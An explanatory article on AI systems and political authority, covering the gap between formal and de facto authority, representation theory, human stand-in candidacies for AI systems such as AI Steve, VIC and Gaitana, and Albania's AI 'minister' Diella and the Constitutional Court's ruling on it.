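# AI in political office: elected AI representatives, votes for AI systems, and the loss of human control over government

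## What does it mean for an AI to hold political authority?

Political authority is the power to make decisions that bind a community, such as passing a law, granting a visa or choosing a government. In today's democracies, people hold this power as voters, elected representatives or officials. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which turn data into predictions, recommendations, text and decisions, already help many of these people with their work. Under some more far-reaching proposals, an AI system could stand for election through a human candidate, receive a government post, vote on behalf of a citizen who has delegated the task to it, or gain a vote of its own. AI systems might also come to make the decisions while all officials and voters keep their titles and rights, which would require no change in the law.

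Whether an AI "holds authority" in any of these arrangements depends on the kind of authority in question and on who is accountable for the result.

### Formal and de facto authority

Suppose a statute gives a minister the power to decide which towns receive money for flood defences. An AI system reads the applications, ranks them and drafts letters giving each decision and the reasons for it. The minister has forty minutes to read several hundred pages, and she signs the letters, having never changed a draft.

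Formal authority is the power to decide that a law or constitution gives to a post or body. The minister holds all the formal authority in this case, since a letter has no force without her signature and she could always refuse to sign. De facto authority is the power to actually settle an outcome, whoever holds the post. If the minister always signs the system's draft unchanged, a town that wants the money would do better to study how the system ranks applications than to lobby her.

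The gap between the two is much older than AI. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separated the right to decide from effective control over decisions, which they called "real" authority, and remarked that a country's president really controls only a small number of the decisions of the executive branch. Their model has a superior, a subordinate and a list of projects that look alike until somebody investigates them. Write *p* for the chance that the superior learns what each project is worth, and *q* for the chance that the subordinate does. A superior who knows the projects picks her favourite, worth *B* to her. A superior who does not know them approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because a blind choice could turn out far worse. The subordinate's favourite is worth on average only a fraction *a* of *B* to her, where *a*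 measures how far their aims agree. Leaving aside the cost of finding things out, she can expect

*pB* + (1 − *p*)*qaB*.

The second term covers the cases in which the subordinate has real but not formal authority. If *p* is 0.1 and *q* is 0.9, the superior follows the subordinate's proposal in 81% of cases and their own judgment in 10%. In the remaining 9%, neither knows enough, and no project goes ahead.

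Approving the proposal is the superior's best choice as long as *a* is above zero, so the model doesn't depend on anyone being lazy or deceived. Aghion and Tirole also list conditions that increase the subordinate's real authority, including overload, urgent deadlines and the division of oversight among several superiors. A minister with forty minutes for the file faces at least the first two. An AI system that can read everything she cannot is well placed to fill the subordinate's role, though its "aims" would be whatever objectives its designers and operators built into it.

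De facto authority may therefore lie partly with those people. In *Of the People, By the Algorithm*, a review of research on AI and political representation, Rymon (2025) stresses that somebody has to translate contested ideas such as fairness into technical parameters, and suggests that representatives may come to design such systems. A minister who chose the ranking criteria herself would still control the general policy on flood defences, even if she never read an application. If a contractor chose them, much of that control would pass to the contractor.

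Under English public law, courts can examine whether the named decision-maker really made the decision. *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, explains that a minister may take advice but may not let the adviser dictate the decision, and cites a home secretary who acted as a "rubber stamp" for the views of others. Sales argues that using an automated system could be lawful if the human can show that they exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the outcome, and considered all the relevant data. The flood minister would struggle to show this. But a court would examine her decision only if somebody challenged it, and until then her signature is enough for it to take effect.

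### The positions an AI system can occupy

Most proposals would give an AI one of six positions. The table shows the formal arrangement for each, which may differ from what happens in practice. The flood-defence system, for example, is only an adviser on paper.

| Position | What the AI system does | Who has formal authority | Who is legally responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Carries out a limited task, such as translating or summarising | The official or voter who uses it | The user, or the user's institution |
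| Adviser | Recommends a decision | The official who receives the advice | That official |
| AI proxy | Speaks or votes for one citizen, following that citizen's preferences | The citizen, if the law permits such delegation | The citizen, on the most natural reading; liability for the proxy's errors is unsettled |
| Director of a human stand-in | Directs the votes of a person who has promised to obey | The stand-in, who legally holds the seat | The stand-in |
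| AI officeholder | Holds a public post with power to decide | The AI system | A person or public body, if the law names one |
| Voter | Casts a vote of its own | The AI system, for its one vote | Nobody, as with human voters |

Responsibility still falls on people because the law recognises two kinds of person, and AI systems are neither. A natural person is a human being. A legal person is an entity, such as a company, that the law treats as having rights and duties. The law firm Pinsent Masons, summarising a statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, reports that AI has no legal personality in English law. According to the firm, AI therefore cannot be responsible for physical or economic harm, but the people and businesses that use it can. The statement concerns private law. Government raises the further question of whether an AI system's output counts as an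 official decision at all.

Human officials rarely face this problem in Britain because the Carltona principle, which comes from a wartime case about the requisitioning of a factory, lets civil servants exercise a minister's functions in the minister's name. FTB's *Government Powers* (2020), a barristers' briefing, explains that the official's decision is constitutionally the minister's own, and that the minister is responsible for it. Sales warns against assuming that the principle extends to automated systems. He sees little trouble where AI assists a human who actively decides each case (a human "in the loop"). Where the human only supervises the process, or is absent from it, the public body has to ask whether it has the legal power to make decisions that way.

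Some powers cannot be delegated, even to human officials. Daly, a scholar of administrative law, discusses two Australian cases in which people had asked the immigration minister to use such a power. Low-level officials assessed the requests, which never reached the minister. The officials decided the outcome, although the minister held the formal authority and no AI was involved.

The AI proxy raises a different problem, because a citizen rather than an official gives the instructions. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent for every citizen that would vote on each legislative proposal based on its owner's opinions and values. *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy*, an essay in AI Frontiers, also describes voters authorising a proxy to vote for them, but calls the idea far more speculative than using AI to help people decide how to vote. Citizens do not have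 to justify their votes to a court, so responsibility for a proxy's vote would mean little more than living with the result, unless the proxy had misread its owner's wishes and the owner wanted redress from its supplier.

When a human stands in for an AI system, the law treats only the human as the officeholder. The stand-in holds the seat, casts the vote and answers for it, and can break the promise to obey the system. An AI officeholder has no such person acting for it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, covers the general problem but proposes no reforms. Legal Cheek, a legal news site, reports the Commission's warning that victims of harm might struggle to obtain compensation, or that the state might have to pay. A title alone does not make an AI system an officeholder in the sense used here. Albania's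 government gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister in 2025, but the title does not establish what the system may decide.

Unlike a proxy, an AI voter would have a vote of its own and would not have to follow any citizen's preferences. Panagopoulou (2025) writes in *Artificial intelligence and democracy* that robots do not vote, "at least not yet".

### Representation

Many holders of political authority also claim to represent somebody. Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) remains the usual starting point for what that claim involves. To represent, in her short definition, is to "make present again" people who are not there themselves. She separated several senses of the word, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sets out together with the test that each implies. Four matter most here: authorisation, accountability, resemblance,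 and acting in others' interests. (Pitkin also discussed symbolic representation, where the test is whether people accept somebody as standing for them.)

Authorisation is the process by which a representative gains their position. An AI system could apparently be authorised, since an electorate could vote for one or a parliament could appoint one, if the law allowed it. This standard is undemanding because it covers only whether the holder gained the post legitimately, not how well the holder does the job. Some philosophers think authorisation requires more. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, argues that a society governs itself only if it authorises important decisions regularly and with some understanding of the reasons for them. On his view, the public could not authorise an AI system's policies if no human could follow its reasoning.

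Accountability has two meanings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the political theorist Jane Mansbridge. One is sanction, as when voters remove a representative who has served them badly. Voters could remove an AI system too, but the threat of removal is also supposed to make a politician responsive beforehand, and it is doubtful that it would have this effect on a system with no career to lose. The other meaning is explaining what one did and why. A language model can produce an explanation for almost anything, but it is disputed whether the explanation matches the process that led to the decision. Having humans speak for the system may not solve this. Rymon describes the risk of a "deceptively justificatory" role, in which officials offer reasons afterward for a decision whose basis they never understood.

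Resemblance, or descriptive representation, is how closely representatives match the people they represent. Programmable Mutter's newsletter essay *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* connects this idea to recent arguments for choosing decision-makers by lot. An AI system has never paid rent or waited for an operation, so it cannot resemble the public if resemblance requires shared experience. If matching opinions were enough, a system built on good survey data might reflect the population rather closely. People still disagree about which kind of resemblance matters, as they did long before anyone considered applying the idea to software.

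The remaining sense, substantive representation, means acting in the interests of the people represented, and it is judged by how well the resulting policies serve them. An AI system might do this well where people agree on the goal and can measure success. Rymon, drawing on work by the political scientists Pascal König and Georg Wenzelburger, notes that automated decision-making needs stable, unambiguous objectives and recurring situations. People have no agreed objective for a system to optimise on abortion or same-sex marriage. Theorists have also long disagreed about whether "interests" means the preferences people express or what is objectively good for them.

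A related disagreement is over whether representatives should be delegates, who follow their constituents' expressed wishes, or trustees, who follow their own judgment. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them his judgment. An AI proxy is designed to be a delegate, while an AI officeholder that weighed evidence and chose a policy would be closer to a trustee. A human stand-in is an odd mixture, because the stand-in is a delegate of the AI system rather than of the voters, who may have expected the system to follow their wishes or may have preferred its judgment to their own. Pitkin thought both views were partly right, because representatives must act independently while the represented must in some sense act through them.

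A person can also become a representative without any authorisation. In the philosopher Wendy Salkin's account, which the encyclopedia includes, an audience can make someone an informal representative by treating that person's statements as the voice of a group. If her account extends to machines, officials who asked a chatbot what farmers think and relied on the answer would be giving it some of this status, perhaps without the farmers ever knowing.

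### The routes to authority

Four of the ways an AI system could gain political authority are formal, meaning that someone has to take a recognised legal or political step.

- Election: voters choose an AI system, for the present by way of a human stand-in whose name is on the ballot.
- Appointment: a government or parliament gives an AI system a public post.
- Delegation by citizens: individuals authorise AI proxies to speak or vote for them.
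- Enfranchisement: the law admits AI systems to the demos, the set of those entitled to take part in a democracy's decisions, a step that would belong to what *AI and Political Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, calls the "contested possibility" of AI rights.

AI systems can gain political authority informally through drift, in which officials and voters keep their formal authority but follow the systems so regularly that the systems hold authority in practice. Drift in government can be part of gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over society as AI replaces people in many small steps, without a takeover.

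Writers on AI safety also use the term "handoff". *Handoff* (2026), an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, defines it as people giving AI systems a position of trust, the power to decide, or both.

A formal transfer of authority can follow drift. Slater imagines an AI system, named Landru after a computer in *Star Trek*, that designs legislation from data about the whole population. People generally agree that its proposals are much better than the politicians' own, and after a while the politicians just adopt them. Years later one politician departs from its guidance, with bad results, and the public is outraged. The citizens then hold a referendum and vote to defer to Landru automatically. Slater concludes that such a society, however well governed, would lack authorisation. The referendum transfers only the formal authority, because the politicians had stopped writing their own policies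 long before.

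## What happened when AI systems stood for election?

No country has held a referendum like the one Slater imagines. But since 2018, people in Japan, Britain, the United States and Colombia have stood for office offering to let an AI system guide or make their decisions. Legally, the candidate was always the person, not the software. All of them lost, most by a very wide margin. Several other "AI candidates" covered in the press never appeared on a ballot.

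### The first candidacies

In April 2018, a man named Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo. He campaigned with a picture of a robot and proposed that software should weigh the likely effects of petitions to the city council. A 2019 opinion piece in TRT World wrongly describes him as a machine. Because he was human, the authorities could register him as an ordinary candidate. He came last of three with 4,013 votes, about 9%, a larger share than any of the later candidates won.

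The other two systems from this period got less far. "Alice", a voice assistant made by the Russian technology company Yandex, had a campaign page for the 2018 presidential election and a slogan about being the president who knows you best. TRT World credits it with a couple of thousand votes. These cannot have been votes in the election, because all eight candidates on the ballot were human. They were presumably expressions of support online. SAM, a chatbot from New Zealand, attracted attention as the world's first virtual politician. Its developers aimed for the 2020 general election, but it never became a candidate.

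Denmark's Synthetic Party, which an artists' collective and a foundation set up in 2022, was also not a real candidacy. The party hoped to represent people who do not vote, and its figurehead was Leader Lars, a chatbot trained on the programmes of fringe Danish parties since 1970. According to infoLibre's *Del chatbot al escaño* (2026), a Spanish survey of AI in election campaigns, the party never stood because Danish law does not allow parties without a basis in legal persons. Japan's Path to Rebirth party made an AI system its leader in 2025, but that is a post within the party and does not require a seat in parliament.

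### AI Steve and VIC

Steve Endacott, a British businessman, stood as an independent in Brighton Pavilion at the UK general election of July 2024. He built his campaign around AI Steve, an avatar of himself made by Neural Voice, a company he headed. Popular Science's *AI candidates are running for office* reports that voters could talk to the avatar, which could hold up to 10,000 conversations at once, and suggest policies to it. The software would transcribe and summarise what they said. Gizmodo's *An AI Bot Could Be the First Artificial Member of Parliament*, drawing on a Wired article, describes a further stage in which ordinary members of the public, called "validators", would say whether they cared about an issue or wanted a policy enacted. Endacott would then vote in Parliament in line with the result, even if he disagreed with it.

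Under this plan, AI Steve would have worked more like a permanent opinion poll than a politician. Endacott called it a "copilot" that would connect politicians with their constituents. He had also written many of the initial policies, so the system did not start from the views of Brighton's voters. Because the candidate was a human, the question of whether British electoral law allows an AI to stand did not arise. Endacott received 179 votes.

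In the same year Victor Miller, a library employee, ran for mayor of Cheyenne, the capital of Wyoming, on a more radical plan. He had built a chatbot called VIC, for Virtual Integrated Citizen, on OpenAI's GPT-4. Miller said that he would let it do "100% of the voting" and would serve as its "meat avatar". There were no validators, and nobody would have counted residents' opinions before each decision. Miller acknowledged to a local newspaper that anyone voting for VIC was legally voting for Victor Miller and would have to trust him to let the chatbot do the work.

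Nover explains in *Introducing VIC, your AI mayor* that Miller had to put his own name on the ballot because state rules would not let him register the candidate solely as VIC. Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, still objected that an AI bot was not a "qualified elector", and he wrote to the county clerk that the candidacy violated both the letter and the spirit of the state's election code. But Miller himself was eligible and remained on the ballot. He received 327 of roughly 11,000 votes in the August primary. If he had won and kept his word, VIC would have had de facto authority over most of a mayor's work, while Miller held all the formal authority.

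A third system from 2024 was a protest against the treatment of human candidates in Belarus. Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, the leader of the Belarusian opposition, presented a chatbot called Yas Gaspadar as a parliamentary candidate and said the regime could not arrest it. Nobody expected the chatbot to take a seat.

### Gaitana

The most developed attempt so far, and the latest according to infoLibre's survey, took place in Colombia's legislative elections of 8 March 2026. Carlos Redondo, an engineer from the Zenú people of the Caribbean coast, stood for the Senate, and Alba Luz Rincón, a sociologist from the Emberá Katío people, stood for the House of Representatives. Both campaigned through Gaitana IA (IA is Spanish for AI), an avatar of a blue-skinned woman whose name recalls an Indigenous leader who resisted the Spanish conquest. La Tercera's *La candidata hecha con IA que compite en las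 elecciones legislativas* explains that they were competing for one of the two Senate seats and the single House seat that Colombia reserves for Indigenous peoples. Voters who marked "IA" on the ballot were voting for Redondo and Rincón.

Reports differ on what the authorities had agreed to. An article by 최 in the South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo says that Colombia's National Electoral Council first refused to register an AI candidate, on the ground that this would be unconstitutional, and later approved a "hybrid model" with human legal representatives. Ynetnews' *AI enters politics* says that the authorities approved two people to occupy the seat and follow Gaitana's directives. The Registraduría, which organises Colombian elections, gave the news agency AFP a much narrower account, repeated in El Dínamo's *Una candidata creada con IA en Colombia busca un escaño indígena* (2026), that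 this was legally a human candidate campaigning by means of an AI platform. The Registraduría's version is safer to rely on, because an electoral authority can register a candidate without endorsing how that candidate intends to vote.

Redondo described the intended procedure before the election, in remarks from AFP that LiFO republished in *Ψηφίζοντας αλγόριθμο στην Κολομβία* (2026). The following account also draws on details from Ynetnews and Dong-A.

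1. A member of Congress introduces a bill, and the platform condenses it. Redondo's example was a bill of 200 pages, which would become five infographics.
2. The platform sends the infographics to its registered members, who numbered more than 10,000.
3. The members give their opinions on the bill.
4. The software sorts these responses into "yes" and "no" and counts them.
5. The side with more than 50% becomes the position of the community, and the platform records the result on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter afterwards.
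6. Redondo or Rincón casts that vote in the chamber.

Members could also propose their own subjects. Redondo said in an interview after the defeat (La República, *Podemos llegar al mundo*, 2026) that the tool had already helped a community of trans sex workers in Bogotá reach agreements about their internal disputes and their identity documents. He said he would have turned these agreements into bills. He also wanted to connect the system to the state's procurement platform so that it could flag suspicious contracts.

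#### Would the AI have decided anything?

The Dong-A article presents the arrangement as the first official recognition of a politics in which AI effectively steers a legislator's vote. Natalia Aase, Gaitana's co-founder, rejected this reading. She told The Bogotá Post that many outlets had written about an AI going to Congress, but "they are humans leading the project". She called Gaitana a consensus tool that organises the information its users provide, and said that the people in the seats would decide the direction of the proposed laws. Redondo's account gave the legislators less discretion. He said that the majority's position is the legislator's vote, and that he and Rincón would have had to respect it.

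The founders therefore disagree, at least in emphasis, about how tightly the platform would have bound the two legislators. Neither says that an AI system would have chosen the legislators' positions. They had some reason to play down the software's role to sceptical voters, but the procedure they describe supports their account, because the outcome depends on a count of human opinions. In the terms of the previous section, Gaitana was a tool, and the legislators standing in for it would have been delegates of the platform's users. VIC would have been much closer to a politician, because Miller proposed to take his decisions from the model.

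The software would still have had some influence at two points. The first is the summary, since few members would read all 200 pages. If a bill on water rights contained a clause letting mining companies appeal against local vetoes, and the infographics left it out, members might approve something they would have rejected. The second is the sorting of responses. When a member writes that she would support a health reform if it protected rural clinics, the software has to count that as a yes or a no, and in a close vote a few hundred such judgments could settle the outcome. Redondo's team acknowledged that it still had trouble with conflicting opinions and data security.

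The number of members taking part also affects how easily an organised group could control a decision. When a reporter asked what would happen if opponents organised against the platform, Redondo replied that sabotage would take a very large majority, around 6,000 people. This is roughly right if nearly all of the 10,000 members respond to every bill, but if only 1,000 respond, 501 are enough. Aase described a requirement that at least 100 people approve a decision as a protection against manipulation, because nobody could manipulate a hundred strangers. The requirement does not protect against a hundred people who join together to get a decision approved.

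The majority on the platform could also easily have differed from the majority of the Indigenous people for whom Colombia reserves the seats. Before the election, Redondo described the membership as Indigenous and Afro-Colombian. Afterwards he told La República that most users had turned out to be of middle or high socioeconomic status, and that the project had failed to reach communities with low incomes or little access to technology. The chatbot also communicated in Spanish, as the journalists Lozada and Chandran note, which would not suit everyone in a country with dozens of Indigenous languages.

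#### The result

The Bogotá Post reports that Gaitana won under 3,000 votes, less than 2% of the votes for the Indigenous seat. Babel's *У Колумбії на вибори до Конгресу йде Гайтана*, a Ukrainian report based on the Colombian newspaper El Colombiano, says the movement ACMIZSAM nominated both candidates. Wikipedia's *2026 Colombian parliamentary election* gives ACMIZSAM only 1,067 votes for the Indigenous Senate seats, or 0.35%, and places it ninth of ten lists. The two winning lists received 88,294 and 72,927 votes. The Bogotá Post's figure may include votes for Rincón in the House contest, which would explain the gap. Redondo said that Gaitana fell from first place in voting intention to fourth at the election. The Senate count does not support this, but he may have meant the House.

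### Could voters hold a stand-in to the promise?

All four stand-ins in the 2024 and 2026 elections (Endacott, Miller, Redondo and Rincón) asked voters to rely on a promise that courts probably would not have enforced.

Many constitutions give legislators a free mandate, which means they may vote as they see fit, whatever instructions they have received. Under Article 38 of Germany's Basic Law, members of the Bundestag are "not bound by orders or instructions and responsible only to their conscience". Article 27 of the French constitution makes any binding mandate void. Article 133 of Colombia's constitution is less explicit. It does not mention instructions, but it requires directly elected members of public bodies to represent the people and to act "consulting justice and the common good", which places the duty of judgment on the member. It also makes them politically responsible to society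 and to their voters, and the word "politically" suggests that the remedy for a broken promise is through politics rather than the courts.

Under a free mandate, Redondo could still have followed the platform on every bill. Legislators are free to defer to a party whip, a spouse or an app, and their reasons for voting do not usually matter in law. But a free mandate means that nobody can compel them to keep deferring if they change their minds. Babel describes a "hybrid seat" in which the two legislators would be unable to vote without first consulting citizens through the platform. This was a description of how they intended to behave, because a vote cast without consultation would still have been valid.

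One mechanism in Colombian law might have given the promise some force. Article 108 of the constitution requires members elected for the same party to act as a bloc and follow decisions the bloc has made democratically. Parties can punish members who defy the bloc, up to expulsion and loss of the right to vote in the chamber. A party could try to write into its statutes that the platform's result counts as the bloc's decision, but whether a court would accept this is untested. The rule would also have achieved little here, because Redondo and Rincón were standing for different chambers and each would probably have been a bloc of one.

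The British position is similar in practice. A House of Commons resolution of 1947 condemns any contract with an outside body that limits a member's "complete independence and freedom of action" in Parliament. Endacott's pledge was not a contract, so he could have kept it without breaching the resolution. A signed agreement with voters obliging him to follow AI Steve would have been firmer, but it is the kind of arrangement the resolution condemns.

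Miller's case differs because the free mandate protects legislators, while a mayor mostly makes executive decisions. Courts can often review how an official reached those decisions. A mayor elsewhere could face a rule like the English one against rubber-stamping that Sales described. A promise to let a chatbot do all the work might then be worse than unenforceable, because keeping it could give people grounds to challenge the mayor's decisions.

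#### If the stand-in ignores the system

If Redondo had won and then voted for a mining bill that 70% of the platform's members opposed, the breach would at least have been easy to discover. With some exceptions, Article 133 makes votes in Congress public and shows how each member voted. The platform would also have published its own result, so anyone could have compared the two. Voters could then have complained, left the platform and voted against him at the next election in 2030.

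Voters could not have removed him sooner for breaking his word, because Colombians can recall mayors and governors but not members of Congress. A court can remove a member for causes listed in the constitution, such as a conflict of interest, but breaking a campaign promise is not one of them. British voters can recall a member of Parliament, but only after certain criminal convictions or a suspension from the House.

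Redondo noted that Colombia will hold local elections in two years, although his team had no clear plans for them. Different rules apply to local office. Under Article 259 of the constitution, governors and mayors must carry out the programme they submitted when registering as candidates, and they can face a recall vote if they don't. A mayor who had registered a programme of following an AI platform could therefore be recalled for ignoring it. It would still be unclear whether the law allows a mayor to hand over decisions in that way.

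#### If somebody alters the system

A change to the system itself would be harder for voters to discover. An operator could rewrite the instructions for producing summaries so that the infographics give less space to the costs of bills the operator favours. Members might then vote yes, the blockchain would record their votes correctly, and the stand-in would vote yes in the chamber, as he promised. The ledger protects the count from later tampering, but it doesn't show how good the summary was or how the software sorted the responses.

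In these cases the stand-in and the operator were also largely the same person. Endacott headed the company that made AI Steve, Miller built VIC, and Redondo created Gaitana with other members of his community. A stand-in who wanted a different answer could therefore have changed the system instead of openly disobeying it. VIC also ran on an OpenAI model, so an update to that model could have changed the mayor's decisions without any choice by Miller or the voters of Cheyenne.

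Redondo says that Gaitana's code is available to universities that want to curate its information or monitor public contracts. Outside inspection would help, provided that somebody also checked that the published code matched the code running on the project's three servers. Voters would also need the original bills, the summaries, the members' responses and a record of each change to the software, in a form that somebody independent had time to examine.

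### What the votes show about public demand

These results are poor evidence that the public wants AI politicians, and Gaitana's result is especially weak evidence. The platform had more than 10,000 registered members, but its Senate list received only about one vote for every ten of them. Some members may have been too young to vote, and others may have signed up out of curiosity. Redondo presented the project as a challenge to the political establishment, and many voters in the Indigenous Senate race were dissatisfied, with 58,539 casting a blank vote, about 55 for each person who chose Gaitana's list.

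The votes do not measure opposition to AI in government either, because people were choosing among candidates. Independents and very small parties usually do badly whatever they propose. To support Gaitana for the Senate, Colombians had to vote in the Indigenous contest and give up their vote in the ordinary one, which filled nearly all of the seats. Redondo blamed the defeat on established politicians and on sensational attacks over religion and AI's water consumption, and thought that Latin America was probably not fully ready for the idea. He was not a neutral witness, but such attacks would have lost votes. The use of AI may also have gained some votes, since a robot on a poster brings a minor candidate far more publicity than they would otherwise get.

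In Japan, Team Mirai, a party founded by people from software and engineering, won 11 seats in the lower house election of February 2026 with about three million votes, or 7%, according to infoLibre. Its Gikai app uses AI to summarise bills and collect citizens' opinions, which is close to the first half of Gaitana's procedure. But its candidates were humans who campaigned as humans and did not offer to hand over their votes. The party also had a distinctive economic policy of keeping the consumption tax while helping working families through tax credits and lower social contributions. Some of its voters presumably supported it for that policy and had little interest in the app.

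Team Mirai's success suggests that AI tools need not put voters off when the people on the ballot still make the decisions. It cannot show how many voters would accept an AI system that made the decisions itself, and of the candidates here, only Miller plainly offered them that. Surveys are better suited to finding out, because respondents can consider the idea apart from any particular candidate.

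## What can AI systems appointed to governments actually decide?

Governments can also give an AI system a post without asking voters. Between June and October 2025, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Albania and Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund each announced that an AI system would have a role alongside their leaders. The UAE called its system an adviser, Albania called its system a minister, and the Kazakh fund said its system would vote. Albania's case is the best documented because the opposition took it to the Constitutional Court.

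### Diella's appointment

Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the Albanian state's website for documents and services. *Albania's prime minister appoints an AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption* (2025), an Associated Press report in Courthouse News, describes it as a project launched with Microsoft's help. In September, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as a member of his new cabinet. It was to handle public procurement, the state's buying of goods, works and services. According to Dawn's *‘Minister’ generated by AI addresses Albania’s legislature*, Rama said the AI would make all decisions on public tenders, which would then be "100 per cent corruption-free".

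That is a large promise, because a tender contains many decisions. For a new school, somebody has to decide that the town needs one, write the specification, and choose how to weigh price against quality. Once companies have bid, somebody checks whether each is eligible, scores the bids and awards the contract, and somebody else hears complaints from the losers. "All decisions" could mean everything on this list or only the scoring and the award. If an AI system did only the scoring, an official could still write a specification that just one company could meet, and the system would correctly choose that company.

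The decrees that made Diella a "minister" were much more modest. President Bajram Begaj signed one on 12 September appointing Rama as prime minister and another on 15 September appointing the Council of Ministers, as Albania calls its cabinet. According to Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama's new cabinet and virtual minister*, they covered 16 ministries and created a virtual ministry led by Diella. But 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën", Kushtetuesja* (2026) explains that both decrees also made Rama responsible for setting up and operating the virtual minister. The wording about Diella does not list any decision that it may take, or remove any decision from the officials who award contracts.

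When Diella first appeared in parliament, it had no right of its own to address the deputies. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* reports that Rama gave it the floor during his own speech, on the ground that the decree had made Diella part of his responsibilities. In a video, an avatar of a woman in traditional dress told the deputies that some people had called it unconstitutional because it was not human. Dawn adds that the origin of the speech was unclear, so deputies could not tell whether they were hearing a model's output or a text by Rama's staff.

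### What Diella has done

The government's website, as reproduced in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, reports that Diella had 972,000 interactions between January and September 2025 and that 36,000 recently issued documents carry its digital stamp. If the first figure is accurate, the assistant had roughly 4,000 interactions a day, so many Albanians were using it.

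But these figures come from Diella's time on e-Albania and are little evidence of how it performs as a minister. The tasks are also different. If a woman requests her birth certificate and the civil register contains her birth, she is entitled to it, so the system that stamps it has almost nothing to decide. Choosing between a cheaper builder and one with a better safety record requires judgment.

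The press accounts of the Constitutional Court's ruling, more than a year after the appointment, describe Diella as a tool for processing procurement data more quickly. They don't mention an award notice that relied on its scores, a published procedure that made its ranking final, or a complaint from a losing bidder, any of which might be evidence that it decides tenders. Officials may be using it to process data, and may even follow its results every time. That would give Diella some de facto authority, but the authority wouldn't come from the decrees.

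Channels TV's *Experts Question Albania's AI-Generated Minister* reported serious technical, political and ethical questions about the plan within about a week of its announcement. In December 2025, the Albanian Helsinki Committee, a human rights organisation, and SCiDEV, a centre for science and development, concluded that the use of AI in Albania was growing fast without a complete legal, ethical and institutional framework to protect rights and ensure accountability (KShH and SCiDEV, 2025). A bidder who suspected that software had rejected her offer would have had few specific rules to rely on.

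#### Assistants for 83 deputies

In October 2025, at a conference in Berlin, Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, meaning 83 AI assistants, one for each deputy of his Socialist Party. They would follow parliamentary sessions, take notes, summarize what deputies missed while out of the room, and suggest whom they should answer. Rama expected the assistants to be working by the end of 2026.

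On this description the assistants would be advisers, and the deputies would keep their votes. But 83 deputies are enough to pass ordinary legislation in the 140-member Assembly. A deputy who receives a misleading summary of an amendment may be corrected by a colleague, but if all 83 receive summaries from the same underlying system, they may all misunderstand the amendment in the same way. It is uncertain how much this would change in practice, since deputies in a disciplined party already tend to follow the leadership.

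#### The dispute over Diella's face

Diella's face and voice belong to Anila Bisha, an Albanian stage and film actor. Dhaka Tribune's *World’s first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026) recounts that she was at home with her family on 11 September 2025, watching Rama present the cabinet, when she saw her likeness presented as a minister. She says this use went beyond her contract. Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reports that she sued the Council of Ministers and a state-owned company, among others, at the Administrative Court in Tirana. bne IntelliNews' *Albanian actor says government used her likeness for ‘AI minister’* (2026), citing Reuters, describes her complaint as use without permission. The two accounts are consistent if she agreed to be the face of a website assistant but not of a minister.

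Her lawsuit concerns consent and data protection, so a victory would not settle what Diella may decide. The government could give the same software another face and continue as before. It could also replace the software behind the current face, and the public might not notice. Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up* mentions corruption investigations involving Diella's creators. These investigations do not prove wrongdoing, and they are not evidence that anybody manipulated the system.

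### The Constitutional Court's decision

Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the wording about Diella in both decrees. The court reviewed the case from the documents in May 2026, rejected the request by a majority on 8 October and published its reasons on 9 November. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reprints the October announcement, and several outlets quote or summarise the full reasons.

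In their complaint, the deputies argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new kind of ministerial structure, and that he had given the prime minister responsibilities found in neither the constitution nor any statute. They also said that the decrees violated the separation of powers and the rules for appointing ministers, and that an AI system could not meet the conditions for holding the office.

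The court could not simply rule on whether they were right because, like many constitutional courts, it may hear only certain kinds of case, listed in Article 131 of the constitution. It considered three of these and decided that the request fit none of them.

#### Why the court could not review the decrees in the abstract

Under Article 131(1)(c), the court can decide whether a normative act of a central or local body is compatible with the constitution. A normative act sets a general rule for an open-ended set of people or situations. This review is abstract because the court examines the rule itself, without waiting for someone to apply it to a particular person.

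A decree allowing any minister to let AI choose the winners of tenders would be an obvious candidate for abstract review. The wording about Diella, by contrast, was addressed only to the newly appointed prime minister and concerned his own responsibilities. The court accepted that it could have a legal effect on him, but found that it contained no general rule and did not by itself create new powers or structures, so abstract review was unavailable.

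The court disagreed with the deputies, who feared that the decrees had created a new ministerial structure, but its reasoning also limited what the decrees could be used to justify. According to 24 Ore, the court wrote that the provision is not an independent and sufficient legal basis for new powers, duties or structures. An official who wanted to defend a contract award by saying that Diella had made it would therefore need some other legal basis.

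#### Why the deputies lacked standing

The second possibility was a dispute over powers between branches of the state, under Article 131(1)(ç). The complaint resembled such a dispute, since the deputies said that the president had interfered with the powers of the prime minister, the Council of Ministers and the Assembly. The court remarked that such a dispute can exist even if the institutions do not consider themselves in conflict. Whether it exists depends on the nature of the powers and on whether one body's act affects the powers of another.

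But the people bringing the case must also have standing, a sufficient legal connection to the dispute. One fifth of the deputies may bring certain cases to the court, and this group, with 39 of the 140 deputies, was large enough. The court held that in a dispute over powers, the group also had to be a party to the conflict or to have suffered direct harm from it. The deputies had not identified any constitutional power they held as a group that the decrees had taken away.

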